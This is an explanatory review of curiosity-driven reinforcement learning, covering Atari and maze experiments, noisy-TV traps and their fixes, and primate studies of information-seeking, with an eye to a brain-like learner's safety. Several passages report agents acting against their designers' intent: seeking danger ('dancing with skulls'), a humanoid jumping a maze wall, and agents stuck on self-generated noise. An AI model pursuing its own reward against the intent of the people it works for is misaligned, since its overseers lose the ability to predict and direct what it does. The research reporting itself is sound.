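| Learning or compression progress | Better predictions, or a shorter description of the past | When improvement stops, through mastery or because nothing more is learnable | Old and new predictors tested on the same data, or a second network that estimates the old error |

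## Experiments with agents that have only curiosity to reward them

A curious agent's behaviour depends on both its surroundings and the formula that determines which experiences earn a reward. The simplest way to find out what the agent will do is to remove every other reward, so that curiosity is its only drive, and observe it. Researchers have mostly done this in video games, because games keep score. They leave the score out of the agent's reward and use it to check how closely the agent's behaviour matches what the game's designers intended.

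### Fifty-four environments

The largest test of this kind is the 2018 *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which the agent controlled both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The agents saw grey pictures 84 pixels across, and their reward was the error in predicting a summary of the next picture.

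Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-game signal as well as the score. Learning programs usually receive this signal when a game is over, and count no rewards after it. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a program that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will reach a high score without any curiosity. Prediction errors are never negative, so a curiosity reward that stopped at death could likewise reward an agent just for staying alive. With the signal removed, losing the last life only changed the picture on the screen, and the rewards continued into the next game.

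Of the four ways of summarizing the picture, raw pixels worked badly everywhere. An autoencoder was somewhat unstable and did no better than the other two, a fixed random network and features learned with an inverse model. The inverse-model features beat the random ones in 55% of the Atari games.

In 75% of the Atari games, agents with learned features scored higher than a program that pressed buttons at random. Agents with random features did so in 70%. Random play is easy to beat, yet the agents sometimes did worse, and Burda and colleagues give *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as examples.

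*Breakout* was one of the successes. The longer a rally lasts, the more irregular the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, and the harder it is to predict what the ball will do. The agent kept hitting bricks because this produced less predictable patterns, and it scored points as a by-product. In a 2018 blog post, OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, reported that a curiosity-driven agent played *Bowling* better than agents trained on the score. The score was not part of its reward, but the scoreboard was still on the screen, and the agent apparently sought strikes because they make the scoreboard flash in a way that is hard to predict.

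In *Pong*, a simple form of table tennis, the curious agent tried to prolong the game against the computer's built-in player instead of winning it. When it controlled both paddles, the rallies grew longer and longer. A single network chose the moves for both sides, so this was not two players learning to cooperate.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the curiosity-driven agent got through several levels when it learned from 128 copies of the game running at once. With 2,048 copies, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The reward stayed useful as training grew, but the agent had not become a more efficient learner, since the larger run also had 16 times as much experience for each update. In the robot tasks, an agent controlling a paddle learned to hit two balls that came within its reach, and a four-legged simulated "ant" developed something like a walk.

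Burda and colleagues also tested whether skills learned from curiosity carry over to new places. They trained agents on the first level of Mario and then moved them to other levels, still with curiosity as the only reward. The earlier training helped agents using either kind of feature on the second level, which has the same daytime colours. On the third level, which has night-time colours, it helped only the agents using learned features, and it helped them less.

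### *Montezuma's Revenge*

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player searches an underground temple whose first level has 24 rooms, with keys, locked doors and many ways to die. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues first trained agents without rewarding them for the game's score. The agents regularly found more than half the rooms, and in one run they found 21. In the best setting, the highest score in four of the five runs was 6,700 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, but the agents did not score this well consistently. Picking up a key earns points and makes it possible to open a door to somewhere new, so a curious agent learns to do it. After many repetitions, the curiosity reward fades and the agent has little reason to continue.

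Adding the score to the reward gave higher and steadier results. The largest experiment averaged about 10,000 points, and OpenAI reports that each run found between 20 and 22 rooms. One smaller but longer run found all 24 rooms and finished the level with 17,500 points. Most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at normal speed.

The agents had particular trouble with one puzzle, in a level with four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, while the reward for saving a key comes much later, if at all. Burda and colleagues found that their agents rarely stumbled on the right strategy, and concluded that the method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch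 an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) got further with curiosity alone. Its agent learns to predict summaries of what it will see over the next several steps, as computed by a slowly updated copy of its own network. Without the game score as a reward, it visited more than 20 rooms on average, while the best published average for random network distillation was 17. It also faced a harsher rule, because its future rewards stopped at game over.

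*BYOL-Explore* includes curiosity-only results for ten Atari games that are hard to explore. The table gives the highest average score each method reached during training.

| Game | Average human | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | Intrinsic Curiosity Module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 7,128 | 10,965 | 1,442 | 692 |
| *Freeway* | 29.6 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,351 | 796 | 955 | 1,040 |
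| *Hero* | 30,826 | 22,079 | 16,964 | 2,567 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 5,147 | 2,306 | 3 |
| *Pitfall* | 6,464 | 1,499 | −84 | −8 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 5,496 | 4,309 | 469 |
| *Q\*bert* | 13,455 | 200,081 | 12,233 | 1,062 |
| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 4,298 | 2,897 | 2,852 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 101 | 400 | 158 |

With curiosity as its only reward, BYOL-Explore beat the average human in three out of ten games. This slightly overstates its performance, because the result comes from the best moment in training, which can't be identified without knowing the score. When the score was part of the reward, the same method beat the average human in eight games, and a version trained on longer stretches of play did so in all ten. Curiosity could lead an agent to places where points were available, but the agent often collected them only when the score was also rewarded.

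### Avoiding death and playing with danger

Burda and colleagues found that the curious agents in the 54-environment study avoided dying, even though dying carried no penalty. Their explanation is that death sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen so often that it can predict almost everything there. Suppose an agent playing *Breakout* earns 1 point of surprise per second at a half-demolished wall and 0.1 at the opening wall, and needs 50 seconds to get back to something unfamiliar. If it dies, it earns 45 fewer points over those 50 seconds.

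If this is right, the agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the opening screen, which was boring. A game that restarted the agent somewhere new after every death would give it a reason to die, and so would test the explanation directly. Dying can even be rewarding in itself. In Burda and colleagues' experiments with *Montezuma's Revenge*, the novelty bonus often jumped when the player lost a life. These results therefore add little to the case for instrumental convergence, which concerns a permanent end rather than a restart.

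An agent's willingness to take risks also depends on whether the designer counts rewards beyond the end of a game. Burda and colleagues describe a player, Alice, deciding whether to try a difficult jump to what may be a secret room. If her future rewards drop to zero at game over, she may be too cautious to try. If they continue into the next game, she only has to spend time playing through familiar rooms again after a failed jump. Agents trained with rewards that continued across games found more rooms.

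Agents that received both the score and the novelty bonus often settled into playing with dangerous objects once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that vanish. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall*. They suggest that the agents may do this because dangerous situations are hard to get into and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep their novelty.

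This is compatible with avoiding death. The opening screen and a safe corner are familiar, but the agent rarely sees a living player in mid-air above a skull. A kitchen robot with the same reward might prefer a knife balanced on the edge of the counter to one in a drawer, because it had seen fewer balanced knives. The researchers noticed the behaviour by watching their agents play, and did not report how common it was or test the explanation separately.

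### Newer agents in larger worlds

By 2026, researchers had moved on from Atari games to environments with more to do. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for being in situations from which it is hard to predict where it will be later. They train a network to match each moment with later moments from the same run, and the agent gets a high reward when the match is poor.

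With no task reward, their agents covered more of two mazes than agents using random network distillation or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and a simulated robot arm moved a cube to more places. In one maze, a U-shaped corridor, a simulated humanoid learned to get out by jumping over the wall, which it did not learn with any of the other methods they compared. The reward did not rule out a jump, and their measure of exploration counted height as well as position on the floor, though the maze's designers presumably expected the humanoid to walk round. A 2025 method by Jiang and colleagues, which rewards situations far in time from anything the agent has recently seen, did better than theirs with the robot arm.

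Mohamed and colleagues also tested their agent on *Craftax-Classic*, a two-dimensional survival game similar to *Minecraft*. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and shelter, and fights enemies. Their agent unlocked more of the game's achievements than three other curiosity methods. It did gather resources, but wood and stone are needed to make tools, and tools lead to things the agent has not seen. The achievements record whether the agent collected a material, not whether it hoarded it, so they do not show whether it gathered more than it needed for its next discovery.

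Older rewards tend to shrink to zero once the agent has been everywhere, but the reward in this method does not. Mohamed and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a simplified case suggests that the agent's pattern of visits would keep changing. That may suit a learner whose main drive is meant to last, although the analysis does not show whether the agent would learn anything from its later wandering.

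Curiosity looks less impressive in *Crafter*, the game on which *Craftax-Classic* is based. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, trained agents there for a million steps each. Some were rewarded for varied experience, some for information gain, and others with a reward tailored to the game's achievements. The agents with the tailored reward outperformed the curious ones on most measures of exploration. Adults who played for at most 20 minutes, with no instructions about the goal, beat the curious agents on every measure. The adults already knew what trees and axes are for, so we can learn little about the reward alone from this comparison.

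The agent rewarded for varied experience ended up with less varied experience than the others, including those pursuing achievements. Lidayan and colleagues measured variety by what the player was facing and carrying, which differs slightly from what the reward measured. Even so, the result shows that rewarding an agent for exploring does not necessarily make it good at exploring.

Other work starts with agents that are already capable. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in most earlier experiments, a designed signal such as novelty or learning progress defines what counts as development. The paper examines what a language-model agent does without a reward or curriculum to guide its choice of activities. Because such an agent has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, its choices are weak evidence about a learner that starts with almost no knowledge and has only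 curiosity to shape it.

### Which curiosity reward explores best

The experiments with games are hard to compare because the rewards, learning programs and games all differ. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), kept the learning program fixed and varied the rest. Their worlds are small maps, mostly with 100 locations arranged in rooms and corridors. The agent starts with no knowledge of the map, keeps count of where each action leads, and uses these counts to plan.

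The experiments compared six rewards. The first three were novelty, surprise and information gain. The fourth, empowerment, rewarded agents for being where many different actions have predictable results. The fifth rewarded surprise combined with varied actions, and the sixth rewarded reaching places that are hard to get to from elsewhere.

The study judged exploration by three standards: how quickly an agent visited every location, how accurately it modeled where actions lead, and how evenly it spread its visits. An agent that quickly searches a house once and then stays in the kitchen does well by the first standard but badly by the third.

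Information gain was usually best for finding every location and building an accurate model, while novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. But the ranking changed with the map. Some maps had a "sink", a room that many one-way passages lead into, much as death in a video game leads back to the start. On these maps, the novelty-seeking agent found all the locations sooner because it headed elsewhere once it had seen the sink. The information-seeking agent tried every untested passage, so it kept falling into the sink.

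Branching paths had the opposite effect. Novelty was among the best rewards on all three measures when the locations outside the sink formed a single line, but it was one of the worst for finding every location and learning the map when they formed a tree. In the tree, the agent would follow a path to rarely visited places and leave other passages untried.

A mixture of rewards avoided most of these weaknesses. Gruaz and colleagues tested agents in 135 variants of their maps. Agents that weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best result on all three measures, and agents that put three quarters of the weight on information gain also did well. Both the single rewards and the mixtures performed similarly when the researchers hid a prize on the map and timed how long the agents took to reach it. This held whether the prize was there from the start or appeared later,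 with or without an announcement.

The agents also behaved differently after thousands of steps. Agents rewarded for information gain earned almost no reward once they knew the map, and their movements became more random. Agents rewarded for novelty kept patrolling the whole map. Agents rewarded for empowerment barely explored, because they couldn't predict what their actions would do in unfamiliar places. They usually stayed in the sink. When the researchers gave them the correct map, these agents spent most of their time in the room with the most exits.

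In these worlds, a direct reward for having options conflicted with curiosity during learning. The study does not show whether a curious agent would still seek control as a way to learn more, because the maps contained nothing an agent could acquire to reach new places. The agents also had perfect memory and could plan efficiently, and Gruaz and colleagues note that the best reward could differ for agents with limited resources.

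### What games leave out

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity may do well in games because people design games for curious players. In a good game, a player who advances keeps seeing new things, so an agent that looks for new things will also make progress. In an office or a power station, the most novel thing an agent could do may be nothing like what its owner wants.

Even in games, the variety and information an agent obtains match its score only moderately. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, calculated both afterwards from more than 2 billion steps of play by various agents in three Atari games and *Minecraft*. The correlation with the score was 0.54 for variety and 0.49 for information gain, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both measures correlated more strongly with similarity to people's play, at 0.89 and 0.79, but Matusch and colleagues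 defined that similarity by which pictures appeared on the screen and did not compare the actions that led there.

The match between curiosity and success weakens further when a task requires a particular sequence of actions. Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore on eight tasks in a three-dimensional world, each with an apple as the prize. In one, the agent has to find a bat, knock down a ball with it, and place the ball on a sensor to open the chamber containing the apple. BYOL-Explore made some headway on two tasks when curiosity was its only reward, and did well on five when it was also rewarded for getting the apple.

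These agents were also very limited compared with the learner Byrnes has in mind. BYOL-Explore's Atari agent compressed each picture into 512 numbers and its memory of the game so far into 256. The agents in BYOL-Explore and in both studies by Burda and colleagues used their predictions to calculate rewards, not to plan. Gruaz and colleagues' agents did plan, but only on maps of about 100 locations. None of these agents modeled itself as having a reward function that it could change.

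The agents also could not act on anything outside the game. An Atari agent can move a joystick and press a button, and no sequence of moves gives it more computing power or access to its own code. Its world had no people to help or harm. The closest any of them came to affecting something outside the game was in the two-paddle version of *Pong*, where the rallies eventually lasted so long that the program running the game malfunctioned. The background started cycling through colours at random, and the paddles stopped responding.

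## Experiments with noise and other traps for curious agents

Almost everything in an Atari game becomes predictable with practice. Burda and colleagues saw no agent get stuck on noise in the games of their large-scale study, so they built an environment where it could happen. It could also happen in an ordinary kitchen, where a robot rewarded for surprise could watch a gas flame or a boiling pan indefinitely, because the flickering and bubbling never become predictable in detail.

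### Why noise keeps its reward

A reward for prediction error shrinks as the agent learns, but it may never reach zero when outcomes are random, as with flips of a fair coin.

Suppose opening a new drawer earns the kitchen robot 5 points, and the reward halves each time it opens the same drawer again. Looking at television static always earns 1 point. The robot opens the drawer three times, for 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points. A fourth opening would earn only about 0.6, so the robot turns to the television. More drawers would delay this, but the robot would eventually learn them all, and then nothing in the kitchen would earn more than static. OpenAI compared an agent caught this way to a gambler at a slot machine.

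The source of noise doesn't have to be truly random, since missing information has the same effect. A robot that can't see the thermostat may be unable to predict when the boiler will click.

### A television in a maze and an unreliable controller

Burda and colleagues tested the idea literally in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or stay still. It earned a point for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

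The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The point for reaching the goal may have helped them, because it gave agents that found the goal by chance a reward other than novelty to pursue. The maze may therefore understate the problem for an agent rewarded only by curiosity.

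In their work on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues trained agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with noisy controls. The game randomly repeated an agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen. Researchers often add this kind of noise to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next picture ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so its prediction error stayed high.

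At the boundary between rooms, a button press repeated by chance decided which room filled the screen. The agent with the prediction-error reward averaged 400 points, fewer than the 2,497 averaged by an agent rewarded only for the score. An agent rewarded with both RND and the score averaged 8,152. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall*. In *Venture*, however, the same prediction-error reward raised the average from 0 to 1,712.

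Some games contain traps that researchers did not add. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports one in *Bank Heist*, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The banks move each time the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module explored at first, then settled into driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

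### Leaving out what the agent cannot affect

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module can ignore a screen that runs by itself, but it loses this protection when the agent has a remote control, because a new picture then shows that the agent pressed a button. In *Bank Heist*, the agent's own driving makes the banks move.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* with curiosity as the only reward. They added an action that replaced the next frame with photographs picked at random from a standard collection. An agent using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did better than one that predicted raw pixels when this action was unavailable, but got stuck repeating the action once it was added.

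For a brain-like learner, many ordinary actions would work like the remote control of a noisy TV. Stirring a pan, shaking a box of dried beans or running a tap would each produce details that the learner could cause but not predict.

### Random networks and disagreeing models

OpenAI announced that RND was "immune to the noisy-TV problem". That may be true if the television shows only ten still pictures, since the agent can learn them all, but it may not be true of static, which never repeats.

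Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that noise can trap RND too. They used MiniGrid, a set of small worlds made of square tiles, and added an action whose only effect was to replace about half of what the agent observed with random numbers. RND explored well without this action and poorly with it. It also failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the random photographs trapped it.

Rewarding disagreement among several models should in principle work better, since their predictions eventually converge even for static. In MiniGrid, agents rewarded this way explored about as well with the television as without it. But the method also failed in the two video games, and in *Super Mario Bros.* it did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that it fails when the trap contains many new pictures. The predictions converge only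 after enough training, and an agent can waste much of its experience before then.

### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own repair has the agent predict how unpredictable each outcome will be. Their network has two outputs. One is its best guess at the next picture, and the other is a variance for each part of the picture, meaning how far the guess is likely to be off. The reward is

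r = ‖s − μ‖² − η Σσ²

where s is the next picture, μ is the guess, Σσ² is the sum of the predicted variances, and η sets how much to subtract. Take a single pixel that is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best guess is 0.5, the squared error is always 0.25, and so is the variance. With η at 1, the reward is zero once the network has learned this.

The training rule divides each squared error by the predicted variance, which favours large variances where errors are large. To prevent the agent from discounting all its errors by predicting a huge variance, the rule adds a penalty, scaled by a number λ, that grows with the logarithm of the variance.

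The researchers first tried this on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture of a 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Ordinary prediction error stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the new reward became equal for both. In MiniGrid worlds of four and six rooms, where agents also had an extrinsic reward, the television hardly affected the new method, but it made an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visit far fewer places. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the method beat all four alternatives when the television was present, but RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did better without it.

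The value of λ matters a good deal. In MiniGrid trials with an early version of the code, agents with λ at 0.1 found 100 new situations without the television and 92 with it. With λ at 1, they found 85 without it and only 5 with it. A designer who knows what kind of noise to expect can tune λ in advance, but a brain-like learner would have to cope with noise that nobody had anticipated.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove exactly the part of the error due to chance. Estimates of variance are least reliable in unfamiliar places, which is where a curious agent spends its time. If the estimate is too high, the agent may avoid something it could have learned.

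### Rewarding improvement

Hou and colleagues call their reward for learning progress Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM. On a version of the digit test, they found that LPM's rewards for the random and the predictable pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400, and until then it rewarded the two kinds of pair differently.

They next tested exploration with no other reward in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. One version had a wall that showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. In the quiet maze, Jiang and colleagues' reward for distance in time from recent situations did best, at 1,276. LPM's average of 1,348 over all three versions implies about 1,269 in the quiet maze. Since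 noise is unlikely to help an agent explore, LPM's higher figures with noise probably reflect variation between runs.

The widest comparison used Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Hou and colleagues placed three rewards at random points and divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells. In the noisy version, the agent could choose to freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table shows the share of cells that agents visited under six of the rewards compared.

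| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time from recent situations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise lowered LPM's score the least, but LPM scored well below the leaders without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain, because each method was run only five times and LPM's results varied by about 15 percentage points. The low scores for Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, even without noise, may be partly due to how a rival team set it up.

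Hou and colleagues gave the agent two idle actions that could bring up random photographs in Atari games, with the game score added to the reward. LPM did best in four of six games. The noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and barely changed it in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's curiosity reward faded until the agent entered a new part of the temple, then rose sharply.

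### Tests from 2026

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests more directly whether a reward can distinguish noise from something learnable. The agent explores a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows it a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern on each visit. The agent starts on the random side of the border and takes 35,000 steps with curiosity as its only reward. The researchers then measure how well its world model predicts the left half.

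The paper's own reward is the current prediction error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors left after each update. If the critic's estimate is too low for a random cell, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic the data to correct it. Learning how hard a cell is to predict is easier than learning its pattern. The critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the world model had learned the left half.

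| Curiosity reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, given only the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that had learned nothing and guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned practically nothing about the left half, which it stopped visiting within a few thousand steps. RND's results depended heavily on what the designer chose as the network's input. The noise trapped the agent almost completely when the input included the patterns. With only the agent's position as input, every cell soon became familiar, and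 the agent did slightly better than one moving at random.

Simple learning progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its noisy signal, which compares errors on a single observation before and after one update. LPM compares the current error with a learned average instead, which should help, but they did not test it. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. An agent that spread its visits evenly would spend half its time on the learnable side, and the randomly moving agent did well spending 43% of its time there.

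Random moves work unusually well in an open grid without walls, and nobody has yet tried the critic in a video game or a robot. Other new methods have had even less testing against noise. Mohamed and colleagues put a region of static into a 256-by-256 grid, and their agent still visited every cell. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes measuring learning progress by how the model's connections change during training instead of by how accurate its predictions are.

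### Abandoned frontiers

A curious agent can also fail where there is no noise, through a problem researchers call detachment. For example, an agent may find two unexplored areas, enter one, and use up the novelty along the way. Later it happens to enter the other. By then the network that measures novelty has partly forgotten the first area, so familiar ground there looks new again. The agent goes back to it and leaves the unexplored places beyond the second area unvisited.

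Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, reward the agent for crossing from the familiar to the new. If n(s) is the novelty of a situation, which they measure with RND, the reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = max[n(s′) − α n(s), 0]

and the agent receives it only on its first visit to s′ in each episode. Without that condition, it could earn rewards by stepping back and forth across the border.

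Suppose a robot must choose between two walks, each through six places. One goes through half-familiar rooms with novelties of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The other leads down a well-known corridor to an unopened door, with novelties of 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. A plain novelty reward totals 3.5 for the rooms and 3.4 for the corridor, so the robot never opens the door. With α set to 1, NovelD gives nothing for the moves between rooms and 1.9 for reaching the door. In practice, Zhang and colleagues got the best results with α at 0.5.

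The experiment tested the idea in four separate corridors that share an entrance, with curiosity as the only reward. The table gives the average number of visits to each corridor, in thousands. The tabular versions of the program keep an exact count of visits.

| Reward | 40 steps long | 10 steps long | 30 steps long | 10 steps long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, with a table | 66 | 8 | 23 | 13 |
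| NovelD, with a table | 26 | 28 | 25 | 29 |
| RND | 0.2 | 70 | 0.2 | 26 |
| NovelD, with RND | 27 | 23 | 31 | 26 |

RND barely explored the two long corridors, where most of the unexplored places were. In a row of seven rooms, it reached the second room sooner than NovelD but was still stuck in the fifth after 9.8 million steps. NovelD had explored all seven by 4.6 million. With the game score added to the reward, NovelD found 23 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 17 for RND.

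Zhang and colleagues also report that NovelD coped well with a noisy television, simulated by blocks that changed colour at every step. The blocks changed regardless of what the agent did, so the agent could not choose to produce noise. Static that the agent can switch on would be a harder test, particularly for the rule about first visits. In Atari games the program checks this rule by looking for an exact match with earlier pictures, so every frame of static would count as a first visit.

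Better learning could prevent detachment without any change to the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise for idealized learners that start out optimistic about everything untried and earn a bonus based on visit counts. A brain-like learner that remembered the unopened door could plan a trip back to it. But better planning would make the noise problem worse, because a learner rewarded for prediction error would find the television sooner and stay there more reliably.

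### Patterns that are learnable but useless

All the successful repairs reduce the reward for what the agent cannot learn, but none adjusts it for whether the rest is worth learning. The patterns in the left half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid are arbitrary, and knowing them helps only with predicting the grid. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in that half, which counted as a success because the experiment tested whether the agent could distinguish noise from structure. In a kitchen, the same reward would be as large for memorizing the speckles on a worktop as for learning how the oven works, if both reduced the prediction error equally.

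Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analysed the best possible behaviour under various rewards, leaving aside whether an agent could learn it. They imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or keep a display switched on. The display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. Over a long enough run, count-based and prediction-error rewards both favour the display. Over any finite period, a reward for information gain favours finding out about the alarm, even if the alarm is of no use to anyone, because the agent has nothing to learn from the display.

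Some rewards for learning can also favour learning less. Viteri and colleagues compare an action that reveals four yes-or-no facts at once with a series of actions that reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. Another reward adds up how far each probability moves at every step. The facts have 16 possible combinations, each with a starting probability of 1/16. Learning all four facts at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a total of 1.875. Each fact learned separately moves the probabilities by a total of 1, so three facts earn 3. An agent with this reward would therefore choose to learn three facts one at a time over learning all four at once.

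A limited supply of trivia, such as the grid's 450 fixed patterns, would not hold a curious agent's attention for long, because the reward fades once the agent has learned it all. An endless supply, such as the Rule 110 patterns that Byrnes imagines an agent generating in its head, could trap the agent. Each new pattern could bring real learning progress until the agent mastered it, so neither LPM nor a critic would necessarily steer the agent away.

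What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. A better model could predict the second robot's movements, which are not random. Bhaskara and Wang say that their critic's estimate includes any error the agent's model is too limited to reduce, so a weak learner with this reward would treat the second robot as noise and lose interest. A more capable learner would find it worth studying, along with many useless patterns that the weak learner could not detect. Tests on small networks therefore cannot show which patterns would occupy a learner with human-like abilities. None of these experiments offered an agent an endless supply of learnable trivia alongside something useful.

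In *Bank Heist*, an agent that predicted pixels and subtracted the predicted noise discovered that the police would not chase its car if it didn't rob banks, as the game's designers intended players to do. It explored the maze well in four of five runs, including two in which it explored extremely well, but gave up exploring in the fifth.

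## Studies of curiosity in people and animals

A brain-like learner would copy the human brain, so it matters whether rewards like those programmers give artificial agents also drive people. Animals explore even when they aren't fed for it. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, reports that rats will leave food to explore an unfamiliar place, and that people in one experiment risked a mild electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. Finding things out is evidently rewarding, but it is harder to establish which quantity the brain rewards, and whether a child could grow into a capable adult if curiosity were their only drive.

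### Information as a reward

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) had two rhesus macaques choose between two coloured targets by moving their eyes. A few seconds later the monkey got a large or a small drink of water, with equal odds whichever target it had chosen. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up a random symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

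Knowing the size of the drink in advance might have let the monkeys enjoy the water more, for instance by getting their mouths ready. So the researchers added a second symbol that always revealed the size well before the drink arrived. The monkeys could now choose only whether to find out immediately or a little later. They chose to find out immediately, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choice of colour too.

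During the first task, the researchers recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These cells typically fired more when the informative target appeared and less when only the random one was available. They also fired more at the symbol for a large drink. The monkey with the stronger preference for information also had the stronger neural response to it. A single teaching signal therefore seems to cover both water and information in this task.

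This differs slightly from the information gain that designers reward in artificial agents. Once a monkey knows the task, it learns only the size of one drink from the symbol, and nothing new about how the world works. The monkey may not value knowledge at all. Suppose the symbol for a large drink is worth 3 points of pleasant anticipation, the symbol for a small drink −1, and a random symbol 0. The informative colour then averages +1, and a monkey that only wanted pleasant anticipation would choose it every time. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their study cannot rule out explanations of this general kind. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers a model based on anticipation that reproduces a later result, in which macaques preferred a target that was always informative to one that was informative half the time.

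### Where the taste for novelty arises

Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, separated novelty from reward. Four macaques saw familiar pictures on a screen. When a monkey looked at certain pictures, they were replaced by a pattern it had never seen. When it looked at others, they were replaced by another familiar pattern. The monkeys got the same amount of juice at the same time whichever picture they looked at. All four looked sooner at the pictures that led to something new.

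Of the 32 dopamine neurons that the researchers recorded, 14 responded more to unexpected juice than to a signal that no juice was coming, but only one was more active when novelty was on offer. In the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, 22 of 103 neurons were more active when novelty was on offer. Many of them began firing before the monkey moved its eyes, in anticipation of the new pattern. When the researchers silenced this region with a drug in two of the monkeys, the preference for novelty shrank, but only for pictures on the side opposite the injection, so the drug had not just made the monkeys sluggish.

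Dopamine neurons do respond to new objects in other experiments, particularly when the animal has not yet learned what the objects are worth. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that these cells respond to novelty because it may lead to reward, while a separate pathway drives the search for novelty for its own sake. They recorded from only one of the regions that contain dopamine neurons, so dopamine neurons elsewhere may behave differently.

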